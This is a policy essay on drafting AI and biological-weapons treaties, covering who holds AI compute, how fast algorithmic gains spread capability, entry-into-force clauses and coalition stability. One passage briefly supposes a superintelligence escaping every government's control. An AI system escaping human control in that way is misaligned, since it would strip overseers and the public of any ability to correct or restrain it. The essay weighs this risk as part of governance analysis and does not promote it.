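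Treaty drafters can borrow the nuclear treaties' method of accounting for a scarce input, tracking chips instead of uranium, as the compute and cluster limits do. But this works only until training ends, because copying a trained model's file, unlike stealing plutonium, leaves nothing missing from the inventory.

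## Working out which countries have the capacity

A limit on training runs or engineered viruses constrains only the countries that could exceed it, so negotiators need a list of those countries. The 1996 test-ban treaty lists 44 states with nuclear reactors. Reactors were a convenient marker of capacity because the IAEA already published lists of reactors. Biology and AI have no such marker, so a drafter has to judge capacity from the inputs each technology requires.

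Negotiators first define the task and its size specifically enough to judge whether a country can carry it out, for example "a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP" rather than "AI". They then list what the task needs, find out who has each item, and ask who else could get it before the treaty becomes binding. They repeat the exercise every year or two.

Whether a country has the capacity to develop a technology depends on what "has" means. The country may host equipment, or its companies may own equipment abroad. It may have the factories that make the equipment, or the people who know how to use it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) splits the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity. For each of 47 countries and territories, it records which elements local companies supply and which come from local territory. Swiss companies supply nine elements,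 but Switzerland hosts only one. Vietnamese companies supply one, but Vietnam hosts four, including plants that assemble and test chips.

Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link proves a government controls the activity, but the difference between the two matters for a treaty. Inspectors would find little to look at in Switzerland, though the Swiss government could regulate nine kinds of supplier. Vietnam could let inspectors into its chip plants, but some of the plants' owners are subject to other governments.

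Drafters also can't learn what governments have only by asking them. Liu and Turobov reviewed 117 policy documents for references to 137 elements. About a third of the references concern four elements: state funding, standards bodies, rules on hosting data, and national datasets. A third of the elements are never mentioned.

### Who has the computing power

Newspapers often report that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* gave these figures in September 2026, and NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* credits nearly the same split to Epoch AI. The American and Chinese figures come from a database of large computing sites that accompanied *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and they show capacity as of May 2025.

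That database covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of global capacity, according to Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, and the group has since retired it. It included only the Chinese systems that researchers could verify, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the database's Chinese figures as lower bounds.

A better source, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, appeared in October 2026. It combines customs records with estimates of China's own production. Customs records show where many advanced AI chips go because nearly all of them pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. By this count, 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026). China got about 18 percent of the chips by number,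 but many were weaker models.

Customs records are least reliable on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI separately estimated that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, so China's true share could be somewhat above a tenth.

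The countries' largest sites differ even more than their national totals. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the biggest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the site's cooling equipment to estimate its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, up from 19,000 in March. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Chips are a bigger constraint than electricity. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Chinese ones, so a Chinese site with the same power supply would do only 40 percent of the computing.

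Horinger is large enough to matter for a treaty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would take about 6,400 H100s a year at half their theoretical speed. Horinger would take about a month at the same efficiency. Its Huawei chips may well be less efficient, but even at a quarter of their theoretical speed, the run would take about two months.

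The same arithmetic applies to countries with very small shares of world capacity. That capacity had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A country with one percent of it would have 150,000, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 16 days if it could use them all together. Negotiators of a treaty that caps training need to identify every country with more than a fixed amount of capacity, a much longer list than the countries that lead by percentage.

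### Owners, makers and users

The location of computing capacity is also a poor guide to who controls it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The US government can regulate these companies wherever they build data centers. Customers can also rent machines in another country. NDTV reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner.

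The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China can now use the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about a million of them abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the institute expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million abroad. Those forecasts must be rough because, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues, the American government cannot know how China uses rented computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

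So the list of capable states should include both Malaysia, which hosts the chips, and China, whose company ByteDance uses them. If only China joined a treaty, inspectors would have no right to enter the Malaysian buildings. If only Malaysia joined, ByteDance could move its work to another country.

A country can host AI hardware without being able to train large models. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of public cloud computing that sorted countries into three groups. The "Compute North" has enough hardware to develop AI, the "Compute South" has hardware suited mostly to running finished models, and the "Compute Desert" has no meaningful capacity. The census leaves out private and military machines, which a treaty partner would most want to know about.

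Far fewer countries can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the processors, two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of the fast memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. China is trying to build its own complete industry under American export controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

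This makes it practical to count new chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers tracking production much easier than finding chips already sold. Half a dozen governments would have to cooperate, including Taiwan's, which most countries do not recognise as the government of a state and which could not easily ratify a treaty.

People are the hardest input to count. Barnett notes that few researchers can meaningfully advance the most capable AI, which might make it hard for a government to recruit them secretly. A chart by the writer Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, attributes nearly all recent training computation to the United States and China. But past projects are weak evidence of what a country could do if it had money and a reason to try. In 2023 a government institute in Abu Dhabi used about 4,000 chips rented from Amazon to train Falcon 180B, a language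 model that required nearly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The United Arab Emirates made none of the hardware and did not need to host it.

### Counting laboratories

In biology, the usual indicator is the number of countries with maximum-containment (biosafety level 4, or BSL-4) laboratories. These are sealed facilities where scientists wear pressurised suits or use glove cabinets to handle viruses such as Ebola, for which there are few or no vaccines and treatments. In 2021 there were about 60 in 23 countries, including some that governments were still building or planning, and about half were in Europe. By 2023 there were 69 in 27 countries. Russia had also announced plans for 15 more.

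Maximum-containment (BSL-4) laboratories are easy to count because they are expensive, take years to build, and nearly all have websites. But they are designed to protect staff and neighbours, and a scientist can make a dangerous virus without one. American government scientists rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus in 2005 in a laboratory one level lower, with extra precautions. Dutch and American teams worked in the same kind of laboratory when they adapted bird flu to spread between ferrets in 2011. Far more countries have laboratories of that kind, and a government willing to risk its own workers could use one with fewer protections.

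Possessing a rare pathogen has also become a weaker indicator of capacity. Officially, smallpox virus survives in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. But in 2018 a Canadian team announced that it had built horsepox, a close relative, from DNA fragments ordered from a company. The project cost about $100,000, and an American biotechnology firm paid for it.

Equipment counts can overstate capacity too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and university-trained scientists in the 1990s, but obtained only a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. Many steps in growing, preserving and spreading a microbe depend on skills that people learn by working in a laboratory, which a register of buildings doesn't record. A drafter would do better to start by using published research to identify countries with groups that can rebuild a virus from its genetic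 sequence or alter how it spreads, and then check for suitable laboratories. The resulting list would miss military and company research, but would almost certainly still include well over 27 countries.

If the treaty is also meant to prevent accidents, the list should record how well each country supervises its scientists. In a 2021 survey, only six of the 23 countries with maximum-containment laboratories scored high on both biosafety and biosecurity. Only five had policies on dual-use research.

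### How quickly the list grows

A list of capable states goes out of date while governments are still ratifying, and in AI there is a simple way to estimate how fast. Let *R* be the computation that a given capability requires today, and suppose that better methods divide it by *g* every year. After *t* years the requirement is *R*/*g*ᵗ. A state that can afford only *C* gets there when the requirement has fallen to *C*, which takes

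*t* = ln(*R*/*C*) / ln(*g*) years.

If *R* is 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest runs, *C* is 10²⁴, the top limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, and *g* is 3, the state catches up after 4.2 years. If its budget also doubles every year, the denominator becomes ln(2*g*) and the wait falls to 2.6 years. Doubling is a modest assumption, because world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A country that kept its share of world capacity would catch up in two years.

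The same gains weaken a limit on unmonitored hardware. Sixteen H100s running at 16-bit precision and half their theoretical speed need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After three years of threefold annual gains, the same capability would need one twenty-seventh of the computation, and the same chips would finish in about 54 days.

Both answers depend heavily on *g*, which nobody knows well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on a 2024 study that put it between 2 and 6. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. That threefold figure measures the efficiency of running models, which may not improve at the same rate as the efficiency of training them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer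 models that matched older ones with less training computation, but its results varied widely.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that *g* is several-fold and possibly ten or more, but that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It adds that much of the gain may come from better training data. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work. It tracked the least computation needed for a model to reach each level of a capability index and found that this halved about every two months. Its overall average used weights that its author chose by judgement. Barnett gave the most recent range, 3 to 60, in August 2026.

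The table shows what these estimates imply for the two examples. The value of 1.5 is hypothetical and describes a world in which research has slowed.

| Yearly gain (*g*) | From 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, fixed budget | Same, budget doubles yearly | Time 16 H100s would need after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 14 months |
| 2 | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 6 months |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 54 days |
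| 6 | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 7 days |
| 10 | 2.0 years | 1.5 years | 35 hours |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 1.0 year | 10 minutes |

The bottom right-hand figure is hard to believe. If 16 chips could do in ten minutes what once took them four years, tiny companies would already be matching the leading laboratories' models of three years ago within minutes. A 60-fold annual gain may describe some capabilities over short periods, but it is a poor basis for a forecast of several years. Annual gains of between 3-fold and 10-fold seem more sensible for planning. At those rates, a state that starts with a hundredth of the computing power it needs catches up in two to four years on a fixed budget, about as long as a treaty might take to negotiate and enter into force.

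A halt on AI development would slow these gains, though it is unclear by how much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch from an older type of network to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. A small cluster would have gained much less from either. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes work at the University of Chicago that found researchers needed large amounts of computation to develop and test the biggest advances. If that still holds, a cap on training would reduce *g* even without a ban on research. Cutting *g* from 3 to 1.5 would lengthen the wait in the first example from about four years to eleven.

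The formula applies only to training. A model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it, as Barnett points out. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and soon let anyone download it. If a treaty restricted the use of a model like that, nearly every country would be a capable state from the day the model could be downloaded.

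### How long a partial halt would last

If some of the leading countries stopped and others carried on, the time available would depend on how far behind the others were. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China stopped as well, the next closest developer would probably catch up in "a couple of years".

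Other evidence supports the six-month estimate. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress puts the best Chinese models about 6.5 months behind the best American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for training. Chan testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives that the gap was several months or more. The Institute for Progress attributes much of China's success to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) estimates that the gap would be about 13 months without distillation. The Chinese government rejects American accusations that its companies use distillation maliciously.

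The 13-month figure gives a rough check on *g*. To close a sixteenfold gap in 13 months, a follower's effective computing power has to grow about 13-fold a year. If more hardware accounts for 3.3-fold of that growth, in line with world capacity, *g* is about 4. That is well within the range of the 2024 study, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both calculations depend largely on data from Epoch AI.

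A real halt in American development would change the lead over China that it relied on. Chinese developers could use distillation to approach the last American models, but with no newer ones to learn from, they would have to make further progress on their own. But American researchers who lost their projects might take their skills abroad. Six months is also only the time until China draws level, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much further anyone would have to go to reach superintelligence.

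The estimate of a couple of years for the rest of the world is much less certain. With threefold annual gains and a fixed budget, a country that starts with a ninth of the computation it needs would reach the full amount in two years. A country that also tripled its budget every year could start with an eighty-first and get there in the same time. Several governments could probably find that much money, and a treaty under negotiation would give them a reason to hurry, since Barnett expects that states anticipating a ban might stockpile chips before it takes effect.

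## Deciding who must join before the treaty binds

Governments could stockpile chips only until the treaty entered into force. How long that takes depends largely on the clause that sets how many countries must ratify the treaty and sometimes specifies which ones. If the number is too high, the treaty may never take effect, but a treaty that requires too few countries may bind only those that were never going to do the restricted work.

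Governments have tried most of the options:

| Treaty | Who had to ratify | Time from signature to entry into force | Notable states outside at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban (1963) | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | 2 months | China, France |
| NPT (1968) | The same three and any 40 others | 20 months | China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 states with two thirds of world consumption in 1986 | 15 months | China, India |
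| CWC (1993) | Any 65 | 4 years | Russia |
| CTBT (1996) | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 states, including industrialised countries with 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 7 years | United States |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Any 50 | 3 years | All nine nuclear-armed states |

The NPT named only three states that had to join before it could take effect, and all three had already agreed to do so. France and China, the other nuclear powers of the time, did not join until 1992, but the treaty could take effect without them.

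The CWC needed ratification by any sixty-five states, which gave the US Senate a deadline. Hungary became the sixty-fifth on 31 October 1996, so the convention would take effect in April 1997 with or without the United States. If the Senate had refused, American officials would have had no seat on the body that ran the inspections, and American chemical companies would have faced trade restrictions. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. Russia, which had the world's largest stock of chemical weapons, ratified it in November.

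The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed only a set number of ratifications to take effect, but this did not bring in the nuclear powers, because they did not want to take part. The treaty forbids its parties to have nuclear weapons. It has 75 parties, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Supporters value the treaty for its moral pressure and its help for victims of testing, but it has done very little so far to restrict the states capable of building nuclear weapons.

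### How the test-ban treaty came to need 44 states

The diplomats who negotiated the CTBT left the rules for its entry into force until last and expected no great trouble, according to Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a disarmament group's history of the talks. Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt wanted every state that could test a bomb to join before the treaty took effect. These states were the five recognised nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan. Singling out the eight would have been awkward, so most proposals included them in a longer list.

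Britain suggested the 37 countries that were to host the main monitoring stations and laboratories. India saw this as coercion and withdrew its stations. The chairman, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, then needed a list that India could not leave. FAS's *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, a commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, explains the three criteria he used:

- The state belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where the talks took place, on 18 June 1996. The forum had admitted Israel and other new members the day before, so this date brought in all eight.
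- It had a nuclear power reactor or research reactor on the IAEA's lists, which gave the choice a reasonable connection with nuclear weapons.
- It had formally taken part in the forum's work that year. This excluded Yugoslavia, whose seat was in dispute after the country broke up.

Bangladesh, which had a research reactor and no interest in a bomb, was also on the list. Its delegate complained that ratification by one of the world's poorest countries would depend on "budgetary arithmetic."

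Ramaker had earlier proposed a way out of a deadlock. If the listed states had not all ratified within five years, the treaty would have taken effect anyway once 75 states had ratified. Any of them could have asked for a conference first, where two thirds would have had to agree. A state that disliked the decision could have postponed its own membership. Russia and Britain rejected this at once. The final text allows the states that have ratified to hold conferences on speeding up ratification, but they cannot waive the list. Several delegates called such a meeting a "handwringing conference", and Acronym thought it could perhaps agree to apply the treaty provisionally but not to carry out inspections.

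Thirty years later, 179 states have ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 are not among them, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Ramaker's fallback would have brought the treaty into force long ago, but probably without most of these nine, so inspectors could have visited Britain and France but not the test sites that cause the most concern.

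### A monitoring network without a treaty

The treaty's monitoring system works even though the treaty is not yet in force. The states that signed set up a Preparatory Commission to get ready for the treaty's entry into force, and it has run the system provisionally ever since. By the end of 2025, 293 of a planned 321 stations met the required standard, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The stations detect tremors in the ground and sound waves in the sea and air, and they sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Floyd (2026), who heads the commission, writes in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* that the network can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT, about 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detected every test that North Korea declared.

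Running the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring system before the treaty takes effect costs less than one might expect. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) gives a staff of 340 and a budget of $139 million for 2025. Spending since 1997 comes to about $3.1 billion. Even some of the nine states whose ratification is still needed help. China brought another monitoring station up to standard in 2025, and the United States donates software.

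The provisional system has no inspections, because the treaty allows them only after it enters into force. Since 2019 the US State Department has publicly voiced concern about Russian and Chinese activities, and late in 2025 President Trump accused both countries of testing, which both deny. If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have requested an inspection. The system's funding is also fragile, as the signatories froze the commission's budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027 while many of its stations were aging.

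Drafters of an AI treaty could copy the provisional arrangement. If signatories began declaring their chips on the day they signed, governments would find it harder to stockpile during ratification, and inspectors would start with a record. But the arrangement also makes staying outside more comfortable. The nine holdouts already receive much of the test ban's benefit, since other countries have stopped testing and the monitoring network would probably detect any substantial test.

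### The arithmetic of naming everyone

If a treaty can enter into force only after 44 states ratify it, and each ratifies independently with probability *p*, the chance that it enters into force is *p*⁴⁴. That chance is 0.41 when *p* is 0.98 and about 0.10 when *p* is 0.95. For the treaty to have a 90 percent chance, each state would have to be about 99.8 percent certain to ratify.

If ratification by any 41 of the 44 states were enough, the chance of the treaty entering into force at *p* = 0.95 would rise from about 10 percent to 82 percent. Iran proposed a similar rule in 1996, requiring ratification by 65 of 68 listed states. Other delegates immediately pointed out that the missing three might well be states with nuclear weapons.

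They were right, and their objection also shows that the arithmetic is flawed, because refusals are not random. Most of the 44 countries had no plans to test a weapon and were always likely to ratify, although Indonesia took until 2012. A few had strong reasons to refuse, and those few watch one another. Russia, for example, revoked its ratification to match the American position. In AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026), Floyd says that China, Russia and the United States need to find a way to ratify together.

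Suppose, very roughly, that the nine missing states fall into four groups whose members would move together: the United States, Russia and China; India and Pakistan; Egypt, Iran and Israel; and North Korea by itself. If each group had an even chance of ratifying, the probability that all nine would ratify would be 1 in 16. If each state instead decided independently, also with an even chance, it would be 1 in 512. Links between rivals help when one bargain can bring in several states, but they also allow one refusal to block several ratifications.

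If a treaty cannot enter into force until a named state ratifies it, that state has a veto, which it can use to bargain. The Kyoto Protocol unintentionally gave Russia a similar veto. The United States had about 36 percent of the emissions that counted towards the protocol's 55 percent threshold for entry into force. After President Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the threshold could not be met without Russia, which had about 17 percent. Russia ratified in late 2004, some months after the European Union had agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

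### Counting capacity instead of countries

Following the Montreal and Kyoto rules, an AI treaty could instead bind once its members hold a certain share of the world's computing capacity. For illustration, we can assume that EU members ratify together and that capacity is split as commonly reported, with 75 percent in the United States, 15 percent in China, 5 percent in the European Union and 5 percent everywhere else.

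| Required share | Smallest groups that reach it | Who has a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 25% or less | The United States alone, or enough of the others | Nobody |
| Above 25%, up to 75% | The United States alone | United States |
| Above 75%, up to 80% | The United States with China, with the EU, or with enough of the rest | United States |
| Above 80%, up to 85% | The United States and China, or the United States, the EU and enough of the rest | United States |
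| Above 85%, up to 90% | The United States and China | United States, China |
| Above 90%, up to 95% | The United States and China with the EU, or with enough of the rest | United States, China |
| Above 95% | The United States, China, the EU and some or all of the rest | United States, China, EU |

The United States accounts for 75 percent of the total and China for 15 percent, or exactly 90 percent together. Any ratification threshold above 25 percent therefore requires the United States to join, and any threshold above 85 percent also requires China.

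A country's voting power can differ greatly from its share of capacity. With a threshold of 80 percent, China's 15 percent would count for no more than the EU's 5 percent, because either would be enough when added to the United States' 75 percent. With a threshold of 90 percent, China would have a veto and the EU's ratification would make no difference. With a threshold of 75 percent or below, the United States could bring the treaty into force alone, so a capacity rule also needs a minimum number of states, as the Montreal and Kyoto rules had.

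The outcome also depends on which estimates are used. On Epoch AI's lower figures, 72 percent for the United States and 10 percent for China, the two countries together would miss the 90 percent threshold, while the United States and the rest of the world could just reach it without China. China would therefore have no veto, though the same clause would give it one under the other set of estimates. Negotiators would have to fix the shares in an annex, as the Montreal and Kyoto negotiators tied theirs to a past year, and decide whether a Chinese company's chips in Malaysia count toward China's share or Malaysia's.

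However, fixed shares go out of date quickly. With world capacity growing 3.3-fold a year, the chips counted in an annex would make up only about a tenth of all chips two years later. The annex would need a yearly update until the treaty entered into force, preferably by a formula that no government could reopen for negotiation.

A high threshold also does not guarantee safety. If the treaty takes effect once its members hold 90 percent of the world's computing capacity, a tenth could remain outside, and one percent is enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold is a reasonable test of whether the treaty is worth starting, but the parties would still have to bring in the countries that hold the rest.

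### Why large coalitions tend to shrink

Each government compares what it would get by joining with what it would get by letting others do the work. Treating states as probabilities or percentages, as this section has so far, leaves out that comparison. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett analysed this choice for treaties that no outside authority can enforce.

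In a simple version of the argument, 40 identical countries can each stop some dangerous activity. Stopping costs a country *c* and gives every country, including the one that stops, a benefit *b*. Because *b* is smaller than *c*, no country would stop alone, but because 40*b* is larger than *c*, all would gain if everyone stopped. Countries first decide whether to join a treaty. The members then choose together what is best for them as a group, while outsiders continue the activity.

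When *k* countries have joined, each member gets *kb* − *c* if they all stop, and nothing if they do not. They therefore stop only if *k* is at least *c*/*b*. Now suppose that *c* is 10 and *b* is 4, so that the smallest worthwhile treaty has three members:

1. With three members, each gets 3 × 4 − 10 = 2. If one leaves, the other two would get 2 × 4 − 10 = −2 by continuing, so they give up, and the one that left gets nothing. All three do better by staying.
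2. With four members, each gets 6. If one leaves, the other three continue, and the one that left gets 12 without paying anything. So it leaves.
3. A country outside the three-member treaty also gets 12. If it joined, it would get 6. So it stays out.

A treaty is internally stable if no member wants to leave (the test in step 1) and externally stable if no outsider wants to join (the test in step 3). Economists first used the two tests in 1983 to study price-fixing cartels, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026). In this example, only a treaty with three members passes both tests, although all 40 countries would get 150 each if everyone joined.

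Changing the benefit produces an unwelcome pattern:

| Benefit *b* | Members of the stable treaty | Gain to each country if all 40 joined | Total gain achieved, out of the total possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 150 | 450 of 6,000 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 50 | 350 of 2,000 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 2 | 68 of 80 |

When each country's restraint greatly benefits the others, a few countries have enough reason to go ahead with a treaty, and the rest can rely on them without joining. When the benefit to others is small, the treaty collapses unless nearly every country takes part, so nearly every country does, but they gain little from it. Barrett (1999) reached a similar result for countries that deal with each other repeatedly. For some problems three countries were too many to sustain full cooperation and for others 200 were few enough, but a treaty of about 200 could sustain itself only if the gains were small.

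The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) explains that in another common version, where costs rise with the square of a country's effort, only two or three identical countries stay together. It also finds that small countries are more inclined to free-ride, because the other members barely increase their efforts when a small country joins. This is discouraging for a treaty that needs dozens of small capable states. Later economists have found conditions under which large coalitions hold together even when the gains are large. Others have added to the model payments to reluctant members, reputation, punishment and links to other issues such as trade. Real treaties are often far larger than the basic model predicts, perhaps because governments use all of these.

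### What a minimum number changes

An entry-into-force clause is one of the easiest ways to change the model's result. Suppose that *b* is 4 again, but the treaty binds nobody until all 40 countries ratify. If the other 39 ratify, the last country gets 150 by joining and nothing by staying out, because without it there is no treaty. It can no longer free-ride on the others. Every country now has a reason to ratify, as long as it believes that the rest will.

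That belief is essential, because one country's ratification can't bring the treaty into force while other required countries stay out. The CTBT has been in this position for three decades. If Egypt ratified tomorrow, eight other required states would still have to ratify.

The threat to have no treaty also has to be credible. If one country refused, the other 39 could still get 146 each by going ahead without it, so they would be tempted to rewrite the clause, and a stubborn government can count on this. Britain and Russia made their threat credible in 1996 by rejecting any waiver, but the states they wanted to pressure still refused.

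Suppose the treaty instead takes effect once any 30 of the 40 countries join. Each of the 30 members gets 110, but each of the ten outsiders gets 120, so every country would prefer to stay out and let others join. A state can't do this if the treaty names it as one that must join, because no other country can take its place. This is the best argument for naming states, but it applies only to states that would rather have the treaty than no treaty. Naming a state that wants to keep the weapon gives that state a veto.

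The clause also offers no protection once the treaty is in force, when a member can withdraw and leave the others bound. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, one power's notice of withdrawal ended the treaty for everyone. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired two years later. An AI treaty could release its members if coverage fell below the level required for it to take effect, which would give each large member more to lose by withdrawing. But this would also let one large member end the treaty, so a vote on whether to continue would be safer.

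How well Barrett's model fits a dangerous technology depends on what governments believe about the risk. In the earlier example of forty countries with a one percent yearly risk each, every country that stops lowers the risk for all by about one percentage point. The temptation to free-ride is then the same as in that model. If instead any single holdout would almost certainly cause a disaster, the last country to stop reduces the risk most, and it protects itself by stopping. Governments would then worry less about free-riding than about cheating by others.

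Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, takes this second view in the magazine Persuasion. He argues that no country would benefit if anyone, itself included, built a technology that could overpower every government. That is true if superintelligence would escape everyone's control. But a government that expects the winner of the race to rule the others believes it would lose a great deal by stopping, and a participation clause is unlikely to change its mind.

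For AI, the most sensible clause would probably name only the United States and China, require perhaps twenty other ratifications, and require that the ratifying states together hold 90 percent of capacity. After three years, a two-thirds vote of those states could lower the last two thresholds. For biology, naming states would be a mistake because too many are capable, nobody can measure their shares of capacity, and each named state would gain a veto. Requiring only a set number of ratifications, as the CWC did, would let inspections and laboratory standards begin while slower governments decided whether to join.

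### Washington and Beijing first

Some group of governments has to write a treaty before any can ratify it. The draft by Scher and colleagues starts with the smallest useful group, a council of the United States and China that could later admit states with significant power or leverage over AI. They want few governments to have a say over changes so that the agreement can adapt faster. They expect the two countries to attract nearly everyone else by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions available if those offers fail.

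The 1963 test ban came about in a similar way. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished it in less than two weeks, and more than a hundred other states joined. The three countries also kept a veto over amendments. At a conference in 1991, most parties wanted to extend the ban to underground tests, but the United States and Britain blocked the change. France and China never joined, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

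Scher and colleagues would give the founders more power than the 1963 treaty did, since its other parties at least had votes. In 1996 India objected that the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty's entry-into-force clause would affect its "sovereign right to decide". It refused to sign and tested nuclear weapons two years later. Other proud and capable states might respond similarly to rules they did not write. A council of two could reduce this problem by offering India, Japan and the European Union seats from the start, though this would slow it down somewhat.

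The larger difficulty is getting the first two signatures, from the United States and China. In September 2026 President Trump posted that the only control AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Lagardien, 2026, *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI*). China's foreign ministry replied that fearmongering and vicious competition would disrupt global governance of AI. Even people who favour talks often advise against a treaty for now. In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander want experts to exchange testing methods and risk assessments without binding commitments or discussion of export controls. Such exchanges might build some of the trust a treaty would need, but they would not limit anything themselves.

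### A coalition of middle powers

If the United States and China will not begin, other countries could. LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits. They hope for a common agenda by the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, and report that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency.

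A coalition without the United States and China could still regulate what AI companies sell, even though countries outside those two have about 10 percent of the world's computing capacity by the usual estimate. An American company that wants customers in Germany and India has to meet their rules whether or not the United States ratifies the treaty. Some of these countries also make things that every AI developer needs, such as Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory chips.

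Middle powers could not easily stop a company from training a dangerous model and using it only at home. If they wrote a treaty banning large training runs, it could end up like the 2017 nuclear ban, which has many parties but none of the states whose behaviour it was meant to change. LaForge and Orr's narrower demand for tests and audits seems a better use of the coalition's strength.

### A standards body before a treaty

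Trager (2026), in a *Foreign Affairs* essay published on 3 December, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI. To avoid the ratification problem, Trager proposes that governments create a standards body through a summit declaration, which Trager thinks they could do within months. Members would agree on safety rules, write them into their own laws, and trade AI technology only with countries that meet the rules. The rules could require outside safety evaluations, forbid models that pose serious biological risks, and allow AI to build its own successors only under strict supervision.

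The model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It assesses whether each country's laws and regulators are effective, without sending inspectors into banks, and publishes lists of countries that fall short. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and some 200 jurisdictions have committed themselves to its standards. It also moves fast. It adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

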